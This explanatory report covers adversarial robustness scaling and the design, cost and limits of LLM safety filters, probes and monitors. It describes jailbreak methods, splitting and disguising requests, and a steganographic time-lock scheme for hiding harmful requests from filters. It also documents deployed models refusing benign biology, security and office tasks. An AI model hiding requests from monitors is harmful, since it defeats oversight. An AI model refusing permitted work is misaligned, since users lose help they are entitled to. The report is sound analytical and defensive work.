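A robust classifier also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness takes many parameters. If a model with p parameters closely fits n noisy examples, each with d numbers, its Lipschitz constant L is at least about

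√(nd/p).

Merely fitting the examples takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with L close to 1, takes roughly nd.

The proof starts from the fact that when inputs have many dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. The chance that a particular smooth function matches n noisy labels is therefore only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

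MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. If the constant in the law were exactly 1, models of different sizes would face these limits:

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
| --- | --- |
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 470,000 | 10 |
| 4.7 million | 3 |
| 47 million | 1 |

Making the fit ten times as smooth takes 100 times the parameters, which is a steep power law. However, a smooth fit doesn't necessarily have a low error rate.

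The figure of 47 million is probably too high. Most combinations of 784 pixel values look nothing like a digit, and the pictures vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates slightly above ten for this effective dimension. Their own range of 15 to 150 lowers the requirement to about 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, the robust accuracy of networks on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

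Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million larger photographs. They assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each picture, and estimated that a robust network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. But one estimate they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40, which lowers the requirement to about 560 million parameters, and the larger of those networks already met that. They call this whole discussion highly speculative.

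The law depends on how the data are distributed. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption that smooth functions are nearly constant on the data. The lower bound on L then falls to about √(n/p), so roughly n parameters may be enough. They note that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, for which nd is about 150 million. They also proved that L is at least about n^(1/d) for a model of any size, so no smooth fit exists once the number of examples grows fast enough relative to the dimension. For 60,000 pictures with an effective dimension of 10, this second bound is about 3.

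*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data that are less tightly concentrated, mixtures of very different kinds of data, models with many outputs, and sequences in which each example depends on the one before. The lower limit on L still grows with √(nd/p) in all four cases, though some need additional conditions on the sample size. Peter also states the constants, which are small. For bell-curve data with MNIST's n and d, the proven lower limit on L drops below 1 once a model has more than about 50 parameters. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, but for now the theorem establishes only how the required size grows, and a figure such as 47 million is a rule of thumb.

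### Does a smooth fit protect new inputs?

The law of robustness concerns how smoothly a model fits its training examples, but users and attackers supply new ones. Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness on the training examples relates to robustness on new ones. Having the number of parameters in the law also doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work from 2023 in which one type of model stayed fragile however many parameters it had, while another became robust at about the size given by the law.

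More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked out part of the connection. Let σ² be the average squared error that noise in the labels makes unavoidable on new data, and let t be the model's average squared error on its training examples. If an attacker can move an input by a distance ρ, the robust error on new data exceeds the robust error on the training examples by at least

σ² − (√t + Lρ)².

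For example, suppose σ² is 0.04, t is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.05. The robust error is then at most 0.0225 on the training examples and at least 0.04 on new data. This guaranteed difference is larger for smoother models, because smoothness protects the training examples, including the noise the model has memorized, but can't reduce the error on new data below σ². A smooth model resists attacks on new inputs only if it also classifies them correctly by a wide enough margin, which the law of robustness doesn't ensure.

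### What more computing would achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with scale. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the pictures are.

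Some of the compute used to make earlier networks robust was unnecessary. Networks with a better balance between model size and data matched the previous record for robust accuracy with 20% less training compute and 70% less compute per answer. The best network in the same study trained on 300 million artificial images, used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, and reached a robust accuracy of 74%, three points above the previous record.

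The study's fitted curves level off near 90% accuracy on attacked pictures, which is about how well people do. Reaching that level would take an estimated 10^30 or so operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times the compute of the study's best network, to reduce failures from 26% to about 10%. The estimate extends the curves far beyond the data and assumes no improvement in methods.

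People score only about 90% because some attacks change what the picture shows. In a small study with human volunteers, roughly one in ten attacked pictures no longer looked like their original class, so a network that gave the original label would arguably be wrong. This part of the error floor comes from the test, which counts only the original label as correct. The altered pictures also weaken the argument from distances between pictures, since they were still far from every CIFAR-10 picture of another class.

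Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 75.28% of attacked pictures and 93.6% of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered pictures. The robust models' averages on three tests are below, with accuracy loss measured against an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

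| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

On ImageNet, the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much as on the other two tests. About half of the comparisons use a related ordinary network because nobody had published results for the exact design. Leaving out these comparisons reduces the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 to 14 points and hardly changes the losses on the other two tests. Only two of the 186 models beat the ordinary network they were paired with, each by 0.4 points.

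*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomized method without adversarial training. Its attack protocol is designed for randomized defenses and differs from the standard one, so the result isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. Taking the figures at face value, the failure rate under attack fell from about 53% in 2018 to about 24% in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly a third of the way to a tenfold reduction.

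### From pictures to prompts

Language models face a less restricted attacker. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any particular harmless request, so developers have no equivalent of the limit of 8 per number and can't specify the full set of inputs the model should withstand.

In 2023, Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved that if a model still has any probability of showing a behavior, a suitable prompt can bring it out. Their theory treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Each sentence in the prompt that the bad writer is more likely to produce shifts the model's predictions toward that writer. If the bad writer starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence is twice as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one, the two are about equally likely after 20 sentences. If the starting weight is cut tenfold, the attacker needs only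 three or four more sentences.

If the theory is right, training that makes a behavior rarer without eliminating it gives little protection against a determined attacker. But the proof assumes that the model divides into two such writers, that they remain distinguishable from one sentence to the next, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. It shows that a working prompt exists but doesn't give the attacker a practical way to find it, and it doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the prompt before the model answers.

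## How much computing do separate safety filters need?

In January 2025, Anthropic's safety filter against chemical weapons added nearly 24% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, the company had a similar filter that added about 1%. Monitoring for a wider range of behavior still takes far more computing, and a filter that uses little computing may miss things that a stronger model understands.

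### From a written list to a filter

Anthropic's filters start from a list of allowed and forbidden content, which the company calls a constitution. The list that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) print in *Constitutional Classifiers* forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medicines. The developers turn such a list into a filter as follows:

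1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for each item on the list, and answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and add known types of jailbreak. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors.
4. They train a small language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

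When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples. Allowed items matter as much as forbidden ones, because without the allowed items the filter blocks too many harmless requests.

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the answer classifier has to judge it before it is complete. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once this estimate passes the threshold. A stop is final, so whether an answer gets stopped depends on its highest score so far. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring each token separately, which is more stable, to using the highest score so far.

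Users can still see some harmful text before the system blocks an answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the part a user would already have seen was harmful.

### What the 2025 system cost

An early version of the filter used classifiers as large as the model they guarded and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of allowed content, more varied examples and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons requests, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The narrow subject helped keep refusals low, since the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic when the researchers applied the same methods to a list that also covered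 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from prices that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the computing. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the model read 19,323 tokens and wrote 607 on average, while the classifiers together read about 19,900 and wrote almost nothing. They multiplied these counts by Anthropic's list prices for each model and compared the totals. Nearly all of the filter's cost therefore came from reading the same long input a second time, and its size depended mostly on how much lower the price per token is for a small model than for a large one.

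### Judging answers together with requests

Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that the separate classifiers tended to miss. One splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has seen the request.

In the January 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer alongside its request. The existing request classifier already did this well, so the new exchange classifier needed no new kind of training. It used 50% more computing than the old pair because a larger model now read the answers.

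Paid attackers then tried to break each system. The researchers counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The old pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate.

Disguising a request also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Because the two attacks differed so much, attackers may be able to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

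### Reading most exchanges cheaply

Nearly all exchanges are harmless, so running the expensive classifier on every one wastes most of its work. In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs a share c of what the expensive one does, and passes on a share q of the traffic, the cost relative to running the expensive classifier on everything is

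c + q.

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, c was about a third and q about 10%, so the total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that. Passing on fewer exchanges would save little computing, since the total can't fall below 0.33.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. A newer version of the large classifier, with more efficient software, cut computing by a factor of three. The cascade cut it by a further factor of 1.8, less than the 2.3 expected from the rounded figures above.

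A cascade blocks a harmless exchange only if both classifiers flag it, but it lets a harmful one through if either classifier misses it. If the first classifier, which uses less computing, misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 2% of those it receives, the cascade misses about 3%. In kinetic proofreading, by contrast, a wrong molecule causes an error only if it passes every stage. A cascade of this kind therefore saves computing and prevents false refusals but doesn't make misses rarer, so the developer has to set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every attack.

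The attackers found 5 serious failures in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as with the exchange classifier. Experts outside the bounty program also found jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Reusing the model's own activity

To get below the cost of the cheap classifier, the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which doesn't read the text at all. As the guarded model processes each token, its units produce a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

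z = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A high z means that the exchange looks harmful.

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computing. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that, on a single graphics processor, separate classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds, while a probe that used activations from the model's own run added about 4 milliseconds.

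The probe was hard to train because each exchange has only one label, and a harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to rate an opening shared by harmful and harmless exchanges as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z), where z is the token's score. In a harmful exchange, a token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

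On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe let through about 1.4% of the harmful answers, nearly as few as the large external classifier, but it flagged more harmless science questions. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small nonlinear probes on an 8-billion-parameter model and found them competitive with separate classifiers more than 1,000 times their size. The probes' F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, were 99% on one test and 83% and 84% on two others.

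*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) warns that a probe used alone may have learned features that merely tend to accompany harm. It proposes a cascade that mathematically guarantees either a maximum number of calls to the more compute-intensive classifier or a minimum level of safety performance. Such guarantees usually assume that future traffic will resemble the examples used to set the thresholds, but an attacker can send inputs that don't.

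In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an external classifier. The decision on that traffic uses a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Because c is close to zero, the cascade's computing use is roughly q, so it now falls in proportion to the traffic passed on.

### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues give these figures for the four designs:

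| System | Computing, with the previous filter as 100% | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the last row is a share of the previous filter's computing, not the model's. If the previous filter added 23.7% to the model's computing, the new one adds about 0.035 × 23.7%, or 0.8%. Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less computing.

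Anthropic also describes the final system's refusal rate as 87% lower than the original's, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. The reduction is about a third when compared with the previous filter as measured in the table. The last step cut computing eightfold and apparently also reduced serious failures, but the final system refused somewhat more traffic than either of the two designs in between. The failure rates are based on very few cases, only one for the final system, and the four systems guarded different models.

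From the first row of the table to the last, serious failures became nearly four times rarer while computing fell by a factor of almost 30. These filters were evidently far from the best possible trade-off between computing and reliability, so we can't tell from the table how steeply the computing needed would rise at that limit.

A filter's measured accuracy also depends on the harmless requests used to set its threshold. Anthropic set most of its thresholds on ordinary chats. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tested ShieldGemma, a publicly available safety classifier, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were the dangerous-sounding ones in XSTest. WildGuard, another public classifier, caught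 at least 97.5% in every combination. A low-compute filter that looks accurate on everyday traffic may therefore do much worse for people whose work often involves requests that sound dangerous.

### Why a probe helps more than a second classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of two external classifiers, one large and one small. This was only slightly better than using the large classifier alone, whereas averaging the large classifier with the probe let far fewer attacks through. The probe seems to help more because its errors are less correlated with the large classifier's. The two external classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the large classifier did.

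The bell-curve model used earlier for refusals gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose two filters have the same separation d. If the random parts of their scores have a correlation of ρ, averaging them raises the separation to

d × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

With d = 5 and a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, the results are:

| Filter | Separation | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
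| One filter alone | 5.0 | 2.8% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.9 | 5.1 | 2.1% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.4% |
| Average of two, correlation 0 | 7.1 | 0.003% |

These numbers are illustrative. The probe's errors probably differ from an external classifier's because the classifier takes only the text as input, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal processing of that text. A model probably has to represent what a disguised request means to answer it. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output.

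### Monitoring for more than one subject

The 1% figure applies to a filter for one group of weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a system that monitors models as they use tools during training and testing. It looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. Small classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and use more computing as a case is escalated. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, varying substantially between workloads.

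The design resembles Anthropic's, so the difference probably lies in how many cases are investigated and how much computing each investigation takes. An overhead of 20% would mean investigating a fifth of all activity if each investigation took as much computing as the activity itself, or a twentieth if it took four times as much. OpenAI hasn't published how many cases it investigates or how much computing each one takes. According to The Next Web, the company also didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, and said that it won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to all public use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

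Judging content carefully can also take a lot of computing. When OpenAI introduced gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that reason about whether content breaks a written policy, it reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to select which content the reasoning model checks.

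### Can a weak filter guard a stronger model?

All of these savings depend on filters that do much less work than the model they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no such filter can be safe for every possible model. Their proof depends on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The solver has to find

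s = r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring the number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Cryptographers assume that nobody can shorten this work without knowing the primes, even with many processors. Whoever set the puzzle does know them, and can replace the huge exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

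For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets 2^4 = 16 at once. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger t.

The proof combines this puzzle with a way of hiding messages in ordinary text:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
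2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally uses random digits to choose each word. The attacker feeds it the disguised digits instead, and it produces a prompt that looks like any other.
3. The guarded model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time. To block the attack, it would have to block harmless prompts as well.

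Changing the threshold doesn't help such a filter, so its miss rate can't fall below some minimum. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing than the model can't detect the message. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read answers, but it holds only if no efficient check could recognize the harm in an answer.

The theorem shows that filtering fails for at least one model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, since they designed it to decode hidden messages. The proof doesn't estimate how often a real filter would miss a real attack, and it doesn't rule out a very low miss rate for the models that companies run. The theorems support the claim that no filter can be guaranteed to work for every model, which is narrower than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that external filters can't make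 AI safe.

A filter that reads the model's answers avoids much of the problem when harm is easy to recognize. A model that decodes a hidden request for weapon instructions still has to write the instructions, and the filter can catch them in the answer unless the model disguises them too. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is trivial in such cases. Their result matters more for answers such as a complicated business plan, whose harm might appear only after someone carries it out.

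The attacks that led to the exchange classifier exploit a mild, practical form of the same weakness, since they rely on the model being able to interpret something that the filter can't. As models improve, attackers may be able to use disguises that impair the model less, and a small filter may fall further behind. A developer could respond with a filter as capable as the model, but processing everything twice would roughly double the computing.

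The proof also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internal workings, but a probe can. Another way around the limit is to have the model judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a harmful request. Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so the system avoids the second reading that accounted for most of the 2025 filter's computing. The judge also becomes more capable whenever the model does.

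With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of conversations, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic uses these self-assessments alongside its other classifiers to find misuse afterward. A 1% false alarm rate would be 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's blocking filter refuses. Self-assessment also relies on the model to report honestly, so it offers little protection when the model is helping the attacker.

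## What did broad safety filters cost the users of a deployed model?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its safety filters sent almost all biology questions, and many about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users were little affected, but biologists and security specialists lost much of what was new in the model. Later filters diverted far fewer requests, partly because they were more precise and partly because Anthropic allowed more. Anthropic's announcements don't show whether more harmful requests now get through.

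### An earlier release in exchange for broad filters

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that day to a small group of organizations that protect important software, but with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5 filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a filter flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Programs that called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless their developers had switched on this fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

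Earlier filters blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because its models had become useful for real research. In one exercise, two-person teams using Mythos 5 designed a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That speed worried the company, but biologists whose requests triggered the filter lost the benefit of it. They lost less than those figures suggest, because they could still use Opus 4.8.

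Anthropic used such broad filters so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Developing precise ones first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and everyone would have kept using Opus 4.8 or a similar model in the meantime. Releasing with broad filters therefore left biologists about where they would have been during the delay, while programmers got a much better model. But biologists were much worse off than they would have been with precise filters, and their losses grew for as long as those filters were missing.

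Anthropic also moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Five percent of sessions and 0.05% of requests

Anthropic's weapons filter of January 2026 refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic. The newer figure of up to 5% counts sessions with at least one flagged request, so the increase may be less than hundredfold. If every session has ten requests, 5% of sessions is between 0.5% of requests, if each affected session has one flagged request, and 5%, if all requests in those sessions are flagged. With 100 requests per session, which is plausible for long coding work, the lower end falls to 0.05%, the same as in January.

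Fable 5's filters also covered more subjects, including most of biology and chemistry and a good part of computer security, while the January filter looked for a few weapons topics. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, broadening the list of weapons had already raised refusals severalfold.

Nor is the 5% a rate of false refusals, because Anthropic meant to divert many of these requests. After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity filters try to tell apart:

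| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
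| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow |

A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems, does legitimate work that falls in the second category. When Fable 5 refused a tester's request, the filter was working as intended, but the tester still went without help. Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the third category a safety margin. In effect, Anthropic set the threshold for blocking low, so only requests that looked clearly safe got through.

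### What users reported and what tests measured

Security specialists complained almost at once. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and Matt Suiche, another specialist, found that a request to write secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. These complaints show that benign requests sometimes set off the safeguards, but not how often.

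Benchmarks give a better idea of the size of the loss. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from several independent testers, who had to decide what to do when Fable 5 didn't answer. Vals AI, which reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, published its scores both ways:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
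| Vals Index, a mix of economically useful tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The filters hardly affected typical work. On the science questions, false refusals lowered the score by 38 points unless the developer had switched on the fallback, which sent refused questions to Opus 4.8 and recovered those points.

The weaker model was a poorer substitute on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step work, the safeguards diverted about 35% of tasks to the weaker model. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on the diverted ones. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not account for the whole gap.

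Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests under this rule because it would have had to hand over private questions.

The filters also interfered with ordinary office work. Anthropic later published results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. In both, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. Neither test is about weapons or hacking, so many of those interventions were probably false refusals.

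### Safeguards that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 had one more safeguard, aimed at people developing competing frontier models, but users were not notified when this one was applied. According to the original system card, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it would make Fable 5's answers less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

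The reaction was disproportionate to that number. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Within two days Anthropic apologized and announced that these flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as other flagged requests did. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

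*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker learns from each notice that a particular wording failed, and can keep changing a few words until a version gets through. To withstand this, the filter has to block a wide range of requests similar to the forbidden ones, so it wrongly refuses more requests. An attacker who gets a weakened answer without a notice learns much less, so a hidden filter can be narrower.

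This is a real trade-off, but the 0.03% leaves out most of the harm of hiding the limit. Users who get a bad answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard weakened the answer, even when the filter never touched their request. They also can't report false refusals they don't notice, so the developer loses a way of finding them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from this episode that training a model to behave well is not enough to guarantee its behavior, and that developers should also make commitments about what they do to it while it runs.

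### The price of closing one gap

On June 12 the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. The filter had missed requests that it was supposed to block purely as a precaution.

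Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how much more often. A large number of programmers were therefore inconvenienced to prevent behavior that, by the company's account, posed little danger. The 19-day suspension helps explain why Anthropic accepted this. A developer has reason to block more than the danger alone would justify when a single publicized miss can take its product off the market.

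### Better filters or looser rules?

A developer can reduce fallbacks by raising the threshold, improving the filter, or removing an item from the forbidden list. All three look the same to users, who get more answers, but they have different effects on how many forbidden requests the filter misses.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional research and drug development.

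The bell-curve model used earlier for refusals shows why the source of such a cut matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the first filter diverted 90% of harmless biology questions and that harmful ones scored 3 standard deviations higher on average. An 85% cut would reduce the share of harmless questions diverted to 13.5%.

| Filter | Separation | False refusals | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
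| At launch | 3.0 | 90% | 1 in 107,000 |
| Same filter, higher threshold | 3.0 | 13.5% | 1 in 35 |
| Better filter | 5.4 | 13.5% | 1 in 107,000 |

If the company had raised the threshold and changed nothing else, misses would have become about 3,000 times as common. It would have needed a much better filter to keep the miss rate constant.

Anthropic's account suggests that the filter became both better at telling harmful uses from harmless ones and more permissive. The company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier, all of which should have helped it tell the two apart. Its diagram also shows the filter's boundary moving toward the harmful side. Anthropic reports checking that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate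 before or after the change.

The next version, Fable 5.1, came with looser cybersecurity rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. It is still not allowed to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan compiled programs for flaws. At one point the announcement describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, but part of the reduction comes from allowing vulnerability searches that the old rules prohibited, and blocking those searches under the old rules was not a false positive.

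The announcement omits how many of the old interventions were for vulnerability searches that are now allowed, so it doesn't show how much the filter itself improved. If 40 of every 100 were, the new rule alone removed those 40, and better discrimination had to remove only 20 of the other 60. If only 10 were, better discrimination had to remove 50 of the other 90.

The 85% figure for biology has a similar problem. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but the Fable 5.1 announcement applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

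There is some evidence about harmful requests the filters missed, but none of it compares the old filters with the new. At launch, an outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in the most severe class on Anthropic's own scale. A developer could loosen its filters considerably and still report both results.

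The remaining loss is easier to measure, because Fable and Mythos are the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. For the next pair, released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific computing. The tests differ, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the filters improved.

### Filters on the fallback models

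A weaker model is a good fallback only as long as it answers. In September 2026, Constantinides and Quick asked several models why saponin, a soap-like plant compound, works best in salty water when a lab uses it to break open human cells in a patient's sample (*Asking open models about molecular biology*). Breaking open the cells helps the lab remove human DNA so that it can look for microbes. Opus 5 answered, but the newer Opus 5.5 declined on biosecurity grounds, with a notice that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable.

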